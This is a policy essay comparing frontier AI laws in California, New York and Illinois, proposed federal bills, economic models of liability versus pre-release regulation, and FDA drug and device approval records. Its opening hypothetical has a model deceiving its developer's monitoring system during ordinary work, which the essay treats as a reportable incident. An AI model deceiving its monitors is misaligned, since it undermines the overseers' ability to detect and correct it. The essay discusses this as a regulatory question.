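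Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in February 2027, gives it to its own engineers in March and releases it in June. During the spring, the developer must send the states a summary of any assessment of the internal use, but it does not have to publish a report on the model. In April the model deceives the company's monitoring system during ordinary work. This counts as an incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even though nobody was harmed. The developer would not have to report the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. In July a thief copies the weights. None of the three laws requires a report unless the theft leads to injury, death or damage on a catastrophic scale. A signatory of the EU's Code would have five days to report the same theft.

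### The audit in Illinois

Illinois has added a yearly outside audit. The audit requirement and the state's requirement to publish a framework both take effect in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer complied and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

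The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's publication rules, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

The other two states considered audits and dropped them. California's legislators removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement that negotiators later removed, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), which blames industry influence. Audits may begin at the federal level before they do in Illinois, because the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary agreement.

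### Can a state stop a release?

None of the three laws gives an official the power to forbid a release on safety grounds. New York came closest. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final version repeals the earlier text and contains no such ban.

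New York and Illinois require large developers of frontier models to register, but do not license the models for safety. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and nothing in either law lets the regulator reject it because a model is unsafe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the unpaid costs. New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules that add reporting duties, which may give it more information but no power of refusal.

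The states can sue for penalties. In California, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Illinois General Assembly's text sets the same amounts. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum in the EU is at least 3%.

The threat of a fine could still influence a release, because a developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. If its framework says it won't release a model with some dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place, the state can fine it for doing so. But the developer can change the framework and has 30 days to publish the revision, so it could apparently relax a limit, release the model and explain the change afterward. The embarrassment of doing this may deter developers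 more than the fine.

### The federal proposals

Dozens of AI bills are before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared House committees in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members did not expect John Kennedy's AI kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

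Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill as introduced did not set a pass mark for the tests.

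Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in the House. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for frontier AI. Its approach was similar to the states', with transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

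In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised bill with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the FDA requires for drugs. Hashim and colleagues observe that this would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act would instead give the regulator a power to block releases. This puts the burden on the regulator, because a model is released unless the regulator acts in time, whereas a slow regulator under MONITOR would delay the release. FRONTIER also has no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would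 presumably have to judge danger case by case. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations.

The SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards, both before internal use and before release. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal here would intervene so long before release. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once.

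The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for harm caused by unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, deals with product liability.

| Point of attachment | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027, in part 2028) | Federal proposals (none passed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Published framework; transparency report by release | The same, plus a filed disclosure statement | The same as New York, with the framework from 2028 | MONITOR: approval. SAFE AI: government tests and standards. FRONTIER (revised): outside evaluation. All three: power to block. Hawley–Blumenthal: participation in federal testing |
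| During internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | The same, on a schedule the regulator accepts | The same as New York | SAFE AI: tests before internal use; possible limits on growth in capabilities |
| After release | Yearly review of the framework; new report for a substantially modified model | The same | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | FRONTIER (original): incident reports and audits. SAFE AI: emergency halting orders |
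| After harm, and after some serious deception by a model | Report in 15 days; penalty up to $1 million for failing to report | Report in 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same as New York | SAFE AI: liability to third parties |

None of the federal proposals has passed. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bills in the next one. Members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, according to Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, but a bill must survive a possible veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as a chance for a modest law.

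### Federal law and the states

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) describes two attempts to do this for AI, both of which had failed by the spring of 2026. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump promised a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace state rules, and the White House published an outline of it the following March. An executive order cannot repeal a state's statute, so the state laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them.

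Supporters of pre-emption argue that 50 sets of rules would be costly, especially for start-ups. Londono makes this case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article on Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI, arguing that a patchwork of rules proved expensive and confusing for earlier digital technologies. That description fits American AI law as a whole, since the states have enacted 150 AI laws, including rules on chatbots. The argument is much less persuasive for frontier models, because start-ups rarely train with 10^26 operations and the three frontier laws share most of their text. A large developer has to track different reporting deadlines, two filings and one audit.

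The state laws also allow for a federal substitute. California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. Illinois goes further and will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own Act, if that law also requires equivalent independent audits. The states would then keep a minimum standard without making companies do the same work twice.

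None of the three newest federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. A federal law of this kind would therefore not resolve the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

### Is disclosure enough?

California adopted a transparency law, SB 53, after the governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The governor also convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 is meant to carry out their recommendations with a "light-touch approach".

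Supporters of starting with transparency argue, as defenders of the EU's model rules do, that nobody can yet write a reliable measure of safety. They say published assessments and incident reports would give legislators the evidence to write one later. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Transparency bills can also attract broad support. The Illinois bill passed the state's House unanimously, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour, according to the Daily Herald. Some opponents think even transparency rules go too far. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on a list of the worst state AI policies, which it associates with "mountains of paperwork".

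The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which a company discloses its risks and investors decide whether to buy. But an investor who ignores a warning loses their own money, whereas the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack may never have chosen to use the model. Disclosing a risk protects those victims only if someone with power over the developer reads about it and acts.

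In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups (2026) argued that the federal government should set binding standards because companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. Without such standards, they wrote, transparency "will continue to fall short". They also asked for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal use and release, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed. In October, Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release.

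The critics are right that the state laws leave a gap, since an official who learned from a confidential summary that a model was dangerous could warn other agencies but could not order the developer to wait. Defenders of transparency can reply that the power to block models is of little use to an official who cannot tell which ones to block. That reply is stronger against a general approval requirement than against an emergency power, because a regulator with that power could act on a clear danger before anyone had agreed on a fixed threshold, as NHTSA does with car defects.

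The laws also provide weaker evidence than advocates of transparency assume. The definition of an incident excludes most near misses, as well as any theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone. Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature anonymised summaries from 2027, and the other two states will follow in 2028 and 2029. If the first summary lists few incidents, legislators will not be able to tell whether little went wrong or the law did not require companies to report what did.

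## Economic theory: when to regulate before harm and when after

Lawmakers in Europe and the American states have combined duties before release with penalties afterwards, and they argue about the mix mostly in terms of burden and cost. Economists ask, more precisely, which rules minimize the combined cost of taking care and of the accidents that still happen. They worked out the basic answers in the 1970s and 1980s for hazards such as toxic waste and new medicines. More recently, several have built economic models of AI regulation.

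### Shavell's four conditions

The standard comparison is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal publication 1984). Shavell argued that the choice between the threat of damages and a safety rule depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability lets the company decide which safeguards to use, which is an advantage if the company understands the risk better than any official. But it only works if the company expects to pay damages. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) argues that liability also costs less to enforce, because courts examine a company's care only after an accident, while inspectors check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong.

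Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this logic. The law leaves ordinary accidents mostly to the courts, while governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the argument in mathematical form. Let x be a company's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm if one happens. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible, so the company should keep spending until another dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that faces only the threat of lawsuits minimises something else:

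x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm, and y is the company's assets. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the most it can pay is min(h, y), the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below 1, or y is below h, the company spends too little.

In this model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard, suited to the average company. As a result, companies that pose little risk spend too much on precautions, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. The standard works better than liability when companies pose similar risks, or when they expect to avoid paying for most of the harm they cause.

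Shavell found that it is often best to use both regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, lower than it would choose if there were no lawsuits, and liability leads riskier companies to exceed it. Only regulation makes companies take precautions when they expect to pay so little in damages that lawsuits no longer affect them. If companies always pay in full for the harm they cause, liability alone is best.

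### Applying the conditions to a frontier developer

A frontier developer knows how it trained its model and what its own tests found, which favours liability. But its information advantage is smaller than a chemical plant operator's, because it cannot list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A government may also know more than the company about some dangers, such as which groups are trying to build weapons. Shavell extended his model to cases like this, in which only the regulator knows something that affects every company's risk. A rule can then correct for companies underestimating the danger.

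Whether a developer can pay for harm depends on how large it is. A large AI company could compensate the family of a child injured by a toy. But Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that a system that killed a million people would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to limit the harm further. Insurance could cover some of what developers can't pay themselves in smaller disasters, but according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), major insurers have recently sought to exclude AI from corporate policies.

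The chance of a lawsuit varies in much the same way. Parents know who sold them the toy, but the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, especially if it was a modified copy of an open-weight model. Shavell had pollution and disease in mind when he wrote about harms that are hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, but his description also fits much AI misuse.

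Frontier developers are so few that regulating them has lower running costs than regulating most industries. A regulator can examine each one closely for less than it would cost to inspect thousands of toymakers and software firms further down the supply chain. For those firms, liability and occasional checks are probably cheaper.

Under these conditions, the need for regulation depends more on the kind of harm than on the company. The same developer may need little regulation for injuries that are small and easy to trace, but a good deal for catastrophes whose damages it could never pay.

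### A developer that cannot pay

Limited assets can give a developer a financial reason to skip safeguards that would benefit society. Suppose a developer can spend $40 million on extra safeguards that would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 2% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth $150 million to society (1.5% of $10 billion), a net gain of $110 million after paying for the safeguards. But if the company can pay at most $2 billion before it goes bankrupt, the same reduction is worth only $30 million to its owners (1.5% of $2 billion), and they would lose $10 million by paying for the safeguards.

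Even a company with the full $10 billion might skip the safeguards. They save the developer money only if it expects to pay more than about $2.7 billion after a disaster, and it would expect to pay less than that if it put the chance of a successful lawsuit below about 27%.

A regulator could require the safeguards, or fine developers that leave them out. Any fine above $10 million would change the company's decision, provided the company was sure to face it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low, but the EU's maximum for model providers, which is at least €15 million, would be high enough.

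A requirement can also waste money, as in Shavell's analysis, if the regulator cannot tell dangerous models from less dangerous ones. For a model that could do only $1 billion of damage, at the same odds, the safeguards are worth $15 million but cost $40 million. Requiring them for every model makes sense only if nearly one model in five is of the dangerous kind. Legislators use compute thresholds to separate the two kinds, and a cruder threshold wastes more money.

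### Why using both can beat either

Shavell's case for combining safety regulation and liability depends on some companies being unable to pay damages or escaping lawsuits. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; final version 1990) gives a reason to combine them even when companies can pay and are always sued.

They studied negligence, under which a company pays only if a court finds that it took less care than the law required. The company has to choose its safeguards before it knows exactly how much care the court will require. Extra care both reduces the expected harm and makes a finding of negligence less likely.

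If the company is very unsure what standard of care the court will require, it takes too little care, because spending an extra dollar on care barely changes its chance of winning and it expects to win some cases it ought to lose. If it knows the standard to within a narrow margin, it tends to take too much care, because a little extra makes it almost safe from liability.

A minimum safety standard raises care in both situations, which helps in the first and makes matters worse in the second. In the first, the regulator should set the standard below the ideal level of care, because fear of the court will lead the company to make up the difference. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that the proof needs one further assumption, which they describe as mild.

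Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as an example of wide uncertainty. It was then a new technology with little science behind it and no agreement on proper precautions. Frontier AI is in a similar position today. No court has a long line of cases showing how much testing a careful developer does, so the theory supports a modest minimum standard combined with liability. The uncertainty remains under the EU's strict liability for defective products, because a court must still decide what counts as a defect in a chatbot.

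Once courts and standards bodies have settled these questions, the same minimum could start to cause excessive care, which has a downside too. Galasso and Luo, cited in Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine the tools, arguing that negligence law alone works poorly when damages only partly compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury, and when potential victims can affect their own exposure.

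### When a test is worth the delay

In Shavell's model, care costs only money. Testing an AI model before release also takes time, during which nobody benefits from it. A second invented example shows that whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on what a developer can still do after release.

Suppose a month of testing before release costs $200 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that 3% of models have serious flaws, that each flawed model causes $20 billion of harm, and that the testing catches half of them. If nobody can stop the harm after release, testing prevents an average of $300 million of harm per model (half of 3% of $20 billion), which is $100 million more than the delay costs.

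If the developer can recall the model quickly enough to prevent nine tenths of the harm, an undetected flaw costs $2 billion instead of $20 billion. The test still costs $200 million but prevents only $30 million of harm, so it would be better to release the model without the test and monitor it closely. This holds whenever a recall can prevent more than a third of the harm.

This gives governments a reason to treat open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release, differently from hosted ones. Requiring the same month of testing could be worthwhile for an open-weight model but not for a hosted one.

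Even when a developer hosts its model, cutting off access will not undo a death or bring back stolen data. The developer can also recall the model in time only if someone notices the harm and reports it, so prompt incident reports weaken the case for long tests before release. In this example, the month of testing is not worth the delay if it catches fewer than a third of the flaws, even when the model cannot be recalled at all. Experiments are needed to measure how many flaws real tests catch.

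### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Another benefit of delay is that society may learn something in the meantime. When a decision is hard to reverse, waiting can be worthwhile even if the odds already look good. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) built a model of the whole economy around this idea in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster", and the more capable it is, the greater the damage. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. For example, they suggest that language models might be impossible to remove from secondary schools even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

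Every year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and extend to the others gradually, speeding up as confidence grows. When the potential damage is large, a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly, because it would do more harm if it went wrong and a short delay gives up little of the benefit when benefits will keep growing for a long time. When the potential damage is small, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

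Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% chance of disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's output grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Society would learn slowly whether a disaster is coming. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance would have fallen only from 20% to about 8%.

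Those timetables are illustrative and unsuitable for planning. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer to a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they stress how uncertain such values are. Their result on the order in which sectors adopt AI is more useful. Companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that is the same for every sector cannot hold back the most dangerous ones if those are also the most profitable, but temporarily keeping AI out of high-risk sectors can. This supports rules based on use, like the EU's high-risk list, and is less relevant to approving individual models.

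The result also depends on the assumption that people learn about the technology's harms as time passes, however few of them use it. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which hidden harms appear only once people use AI widely.

A small version of his model shows the difference. AI brings benefits worth 1 in each of two periods, but if it is harmful it also does damage worth 4. If the chance that it is harmful is 30%, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2 (1 minus 30% of 4). Full use reveals the truth, though, so society keeps AI in the second period only if it is safe, for an average gain of 0.7. Releasing it is worthwhile although the first period, taken alone, is a bad bet. If nobody could learn anything, society should use AI only when the chance of harm was below 25%. Learning raises that limit to 40% if both periods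 count equally. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints the general formula with a sign reversed, which would give 67%, but the payoffs in the same draft lead to 40%.)

Gans also analysed the case where society cannot reverse adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of early use, compared with no learning. An optimist here expects AI to do more good than harm on average, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

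| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Harms appear only in use | More early use | Less for an optimist; more for a pessimist, if use could change the verdict |
| Harms can be found without use | No change | Less for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

Which row applies to AI probably depends on the harm. Gans expects learning in the laboratory to work where the laboratory resembles real use, as it does for many physical products, and to work less well where the outcome depends on how people respond. Researchers can try to find out in a laboratory whether a model gives expert help with a weapon, but they would struggle to learn there how several years of using a chatbot for homework affect a teenager. On this view, testing before release suits the catastrophic risks in the American state laws better than it suits slow social harms.

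Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has applied the idea of learning by use more widely. In an interview quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues, he accepted that some cyber and biological risks are real and could be serious, but said that the only appropriate way to address risks is to "ship product and learn". But Gans's optimist should slow down when the risk is an attack that nobody can reverse.

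### When the developer and the regulator disagree

Letting a limited group use the model first is a middle course between full release and none. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) originally found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough by itself. When tests were cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result, even for developers with limited liability.

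By May 2026 the paper's main conclusion had changed. In the newer version, the best policy has two stages and does not need liability. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first restricts the model to a test group, then uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the model's withdrawal.

The newer argument assumes that the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. An optimistic developer expects few accidents, and so expects to pay little in damages, even if it could afford to pay for all the harm. If the developer in the $40 million example had unlimited money but believed a disaster was only a quarter as likely as the regulator thinks, it would value the safeguards at $37.5 million and still wouldn't buy them. The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to set the tax correctly, it would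 have to know what the developer believes, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be worried. A cap on the number of users doesn't require this information.

In this model the first few users reveal the most, so a small test usually has some value. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Anthropic voluntarily took this approach in April 2026, when it gave a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model through Project Glasswing. No frontier-model law now in force in the EU or the American states requires such a first stage.

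One weakness of the proof is that Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's own beliefs about the risk. If an overly pessimistic regulator blocked useful models, their calculation would count this as a success. They mention the danger that large companies will capture the regulator, but their economic model leaves out both this and competition between developers. The second stage also requires that the regulator be able to reverse a release. If it can't, its only decision is whether to allow or forbid the model at the start.

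They expect liability to work well where developers clearly know more than the regulator, the two largely agree about the danger, and courts can make companies pay, so they do not claim that approval is always best.

### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. To address this problem of limited assets, Weil wants courts to "pull forward" the liability. When a model causes a smaller accident that points to the same danger, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that the goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

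If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion. If there were a 10% chance that a smaller, related accident reached court first, the court would have to award about $10 billion for the developer's expected liability to equal that harm. A company with $2 billion could not pay that, so the problem of limited assets also applies to awards for smaller accidents.

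Compulsory insurance would help. Weil now proposes strict liability along with insurance cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). The plan would need insurers willing to sell such cover, but some are trying to avoid AI altogether.

Weil accepts some of the other objections. Developers might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without making a catastrophe any less likely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* replies that the damages formula should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that the largest awards follow accidents that a company can prevent only by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Some catastrophes may also happen without a smaller accident first. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil adds that liability cannot hold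 a developer responsible for progress that pushes its rivals to move faster and take less care.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Liability has one clear advantage, which is that nobody in government has to decide which safeguards are right. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and decide how far one accident is evidence of that risk. A judge or jury is unlikely to find this easier than a specialist agency would.

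### The missing numbers

All these results depend on quantities that nobody has measured for AI, including the chance of a disaster, the share of harm a recall could prevent, and the cost of a month's delay. Small changes in these quantities can reverse the advice. In the testing example, if 1% of models have the flaw instead of 3%, the test prevents $100 million of harm and no longer justifies a $200 million delay, even when nobody can stop the harm. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of three.

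Better computer models alone will not fill the gap. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market that includes a regulator, but it compares benchmark designs rather than ways of regulating.

Some of the quantities are measurable. Researchers can plant flaws in a model and count how many a test finds, and a regulator can time how long a developer takes to withdraw a faulty model. The frequency of catastrophes is harder to estimate because there is no record of past cases.

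The economists' models of AI also begin when people outside the company start using the technology, so they leave out harm during testing and internal use. The month of testing in the example would be much less valuable if the AI model were already working inside the company with internet access during that month.

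## The record of drug and device approval, and whether it carries over to AI

Nobody has measured how many dangerous AI models a check before release would catch. Medicine has decades of data on a similar question, because regulators require tests before sale and publish much of what goes wrong afterwards. People who want governments to license frontier models often cite the FDA as the example to copy.

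### What drug trials miss

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and public safety notices from the FDA. Over a median follow-up of almost 12 years, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. The first event typically came about four years after approval.

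Only three drugs left the market. The other 120 events were warnings and notices, after which doctors could keep prescribing the drug, knowing more about its risks. The FDA therefore approves drugs without knowing a good deal about their risks, but this does not mean it should have refused a third of these drugs.

Drug trials are often too small to detect rare harms. Most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. Even a perfectly run trial that gives it to 1,000 people would have an 18% chance of including at least one case, and a single case would prove little. Once a million people have taken the drug, there will be about 200 cases, so someone has to monitor for this harm after the drug goes on sale.

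Drugs approved in a hurry may have more safety problems. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs such as a shrinking tumour, had 2.2 times as many safety events as other drugs. Drugs approved close to the agency's deadline had 1.9 times as many. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. These drugs probably had the clearest evidence, and if so, the length of a review is a poor measure of its quality.

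In newer work on cancer drugs, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs* found that 36 of 52 drugs with accelerated approval (69%) had a later safety action. This share is high partly because the study also counted ordinary additions to the label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) would qualify under the three categories that Downing and colleagues used. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* found that 14 of 37 drugs gained a new boxed warning after approval. The number of boxed warnings stopped changing after five years for 31 of the 37, so monitoring seems to find most of the worst problems fairly early.

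### Do weaker reviews lead to more device recalls?

The FDA reviews medical devices by two main routes, which allows a comparison between strict and lighter review. High-risk devices such as pacemakers need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with a clinical trial. Moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs normally need only 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often with laboratory tests alone.

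*Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the FDA thought serious injury or death was possible. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through the 510(k) route and 21 (19%) through full approval. The study concluded that the system needed reform, and other researchers reported similar patterns.

These are counts of failures without counts of products, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) instead started from every device that reached the American market over ten years.

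| | 510(k) clearance | Full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reaching the market, 2008–2017 | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share recalled by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a recall in the most dangerous class | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Share of all recalls | 97.3% | 2.7% |

Dubin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that fully approved devices would be recalled less often than devices without full approval. After adjusting for time on the market, they found that fully approved devices had 2.7 times the rate of recall and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

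The FDA sends the riskiest devices to the strict route and watches them more closely afterwards, so more recalls are to be expected even if the review works well. To measure the effect of the review, researchers would need to compare similar devices that went through different routes. The older data offer a hint of such a comparison. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that 13 of the 80 devices in Zuckerman's 510(k) group belonged to the high-risk class that is supposed to get full approval. It is unclear whether a full review would have caught their faults, since the trials behind full approvals can be weak too. Dubin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that only 27% of the studies supporting approved heart devices were randomised.

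Researchers also disagree about what counts as one device. A maker can change a fully approved device by filing a supplement, and one device may have dozens of supplements, often with little or no new clinical data. The FDA treats all the versions as a single product, so if a later change causes a fault, the recall is recorded against the original approval. An earlier team reported nearly 6,000 fully approved devices in nine years, with a 0.45% chance of the most serious kind of recall. Dubin and colleagues found 310 devices and a risk of about 6%, and they suspect that the earlier team counted supplements as separate devices. The recall rate for a product that changes constantly depends heavily on which changes count as making it a new product.

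### Devices that reached Europe first

In the 2000s, a maker could get a European CE mark by showing that its device was safe and worked as intended, while the US FDA also wanted evidence that a high-risk device helped patients. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. The United States also approved 206 of them, and 63% of those were approved in Europe first, according to Fierce Biotech's *Devices first approved in EU more likely to encounter safety issues*.

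Of the devices that Europe approved first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those that the United States approved first. After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 6.2.

This is better evidence than Zuckerman's, because it includes devices that never caused problems and compares products of similar kinds. But it is not an experiment, since makers choose where to launch. The Europe-first group also includes the 103 devices that had no American approval. Some of their makers may not have sought it because they doubted they would get it.

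European patients got many devices sooner, but the benefit may have been smaller than the approval dates suggest. A researcher on the study told TCTMD that European doctors seemed to wait for American trial results before recommending a device (*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*). If so, they were relying on evidence that the stricter American system had produced. That evidence was often hard to find, because only 37 of the 75 devices that the study classed as major had published results from their main trials, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016).

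### Medical devices that contain AI

Most AI-enabled medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 of them against the FDA's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 (6.3%), some repeatedly. Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

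Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. The association with company type was even stronger, with publicly traded companies making 53% of the devices but accounting for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another possible explanation is that they sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. The analysis did not adjust for sales.

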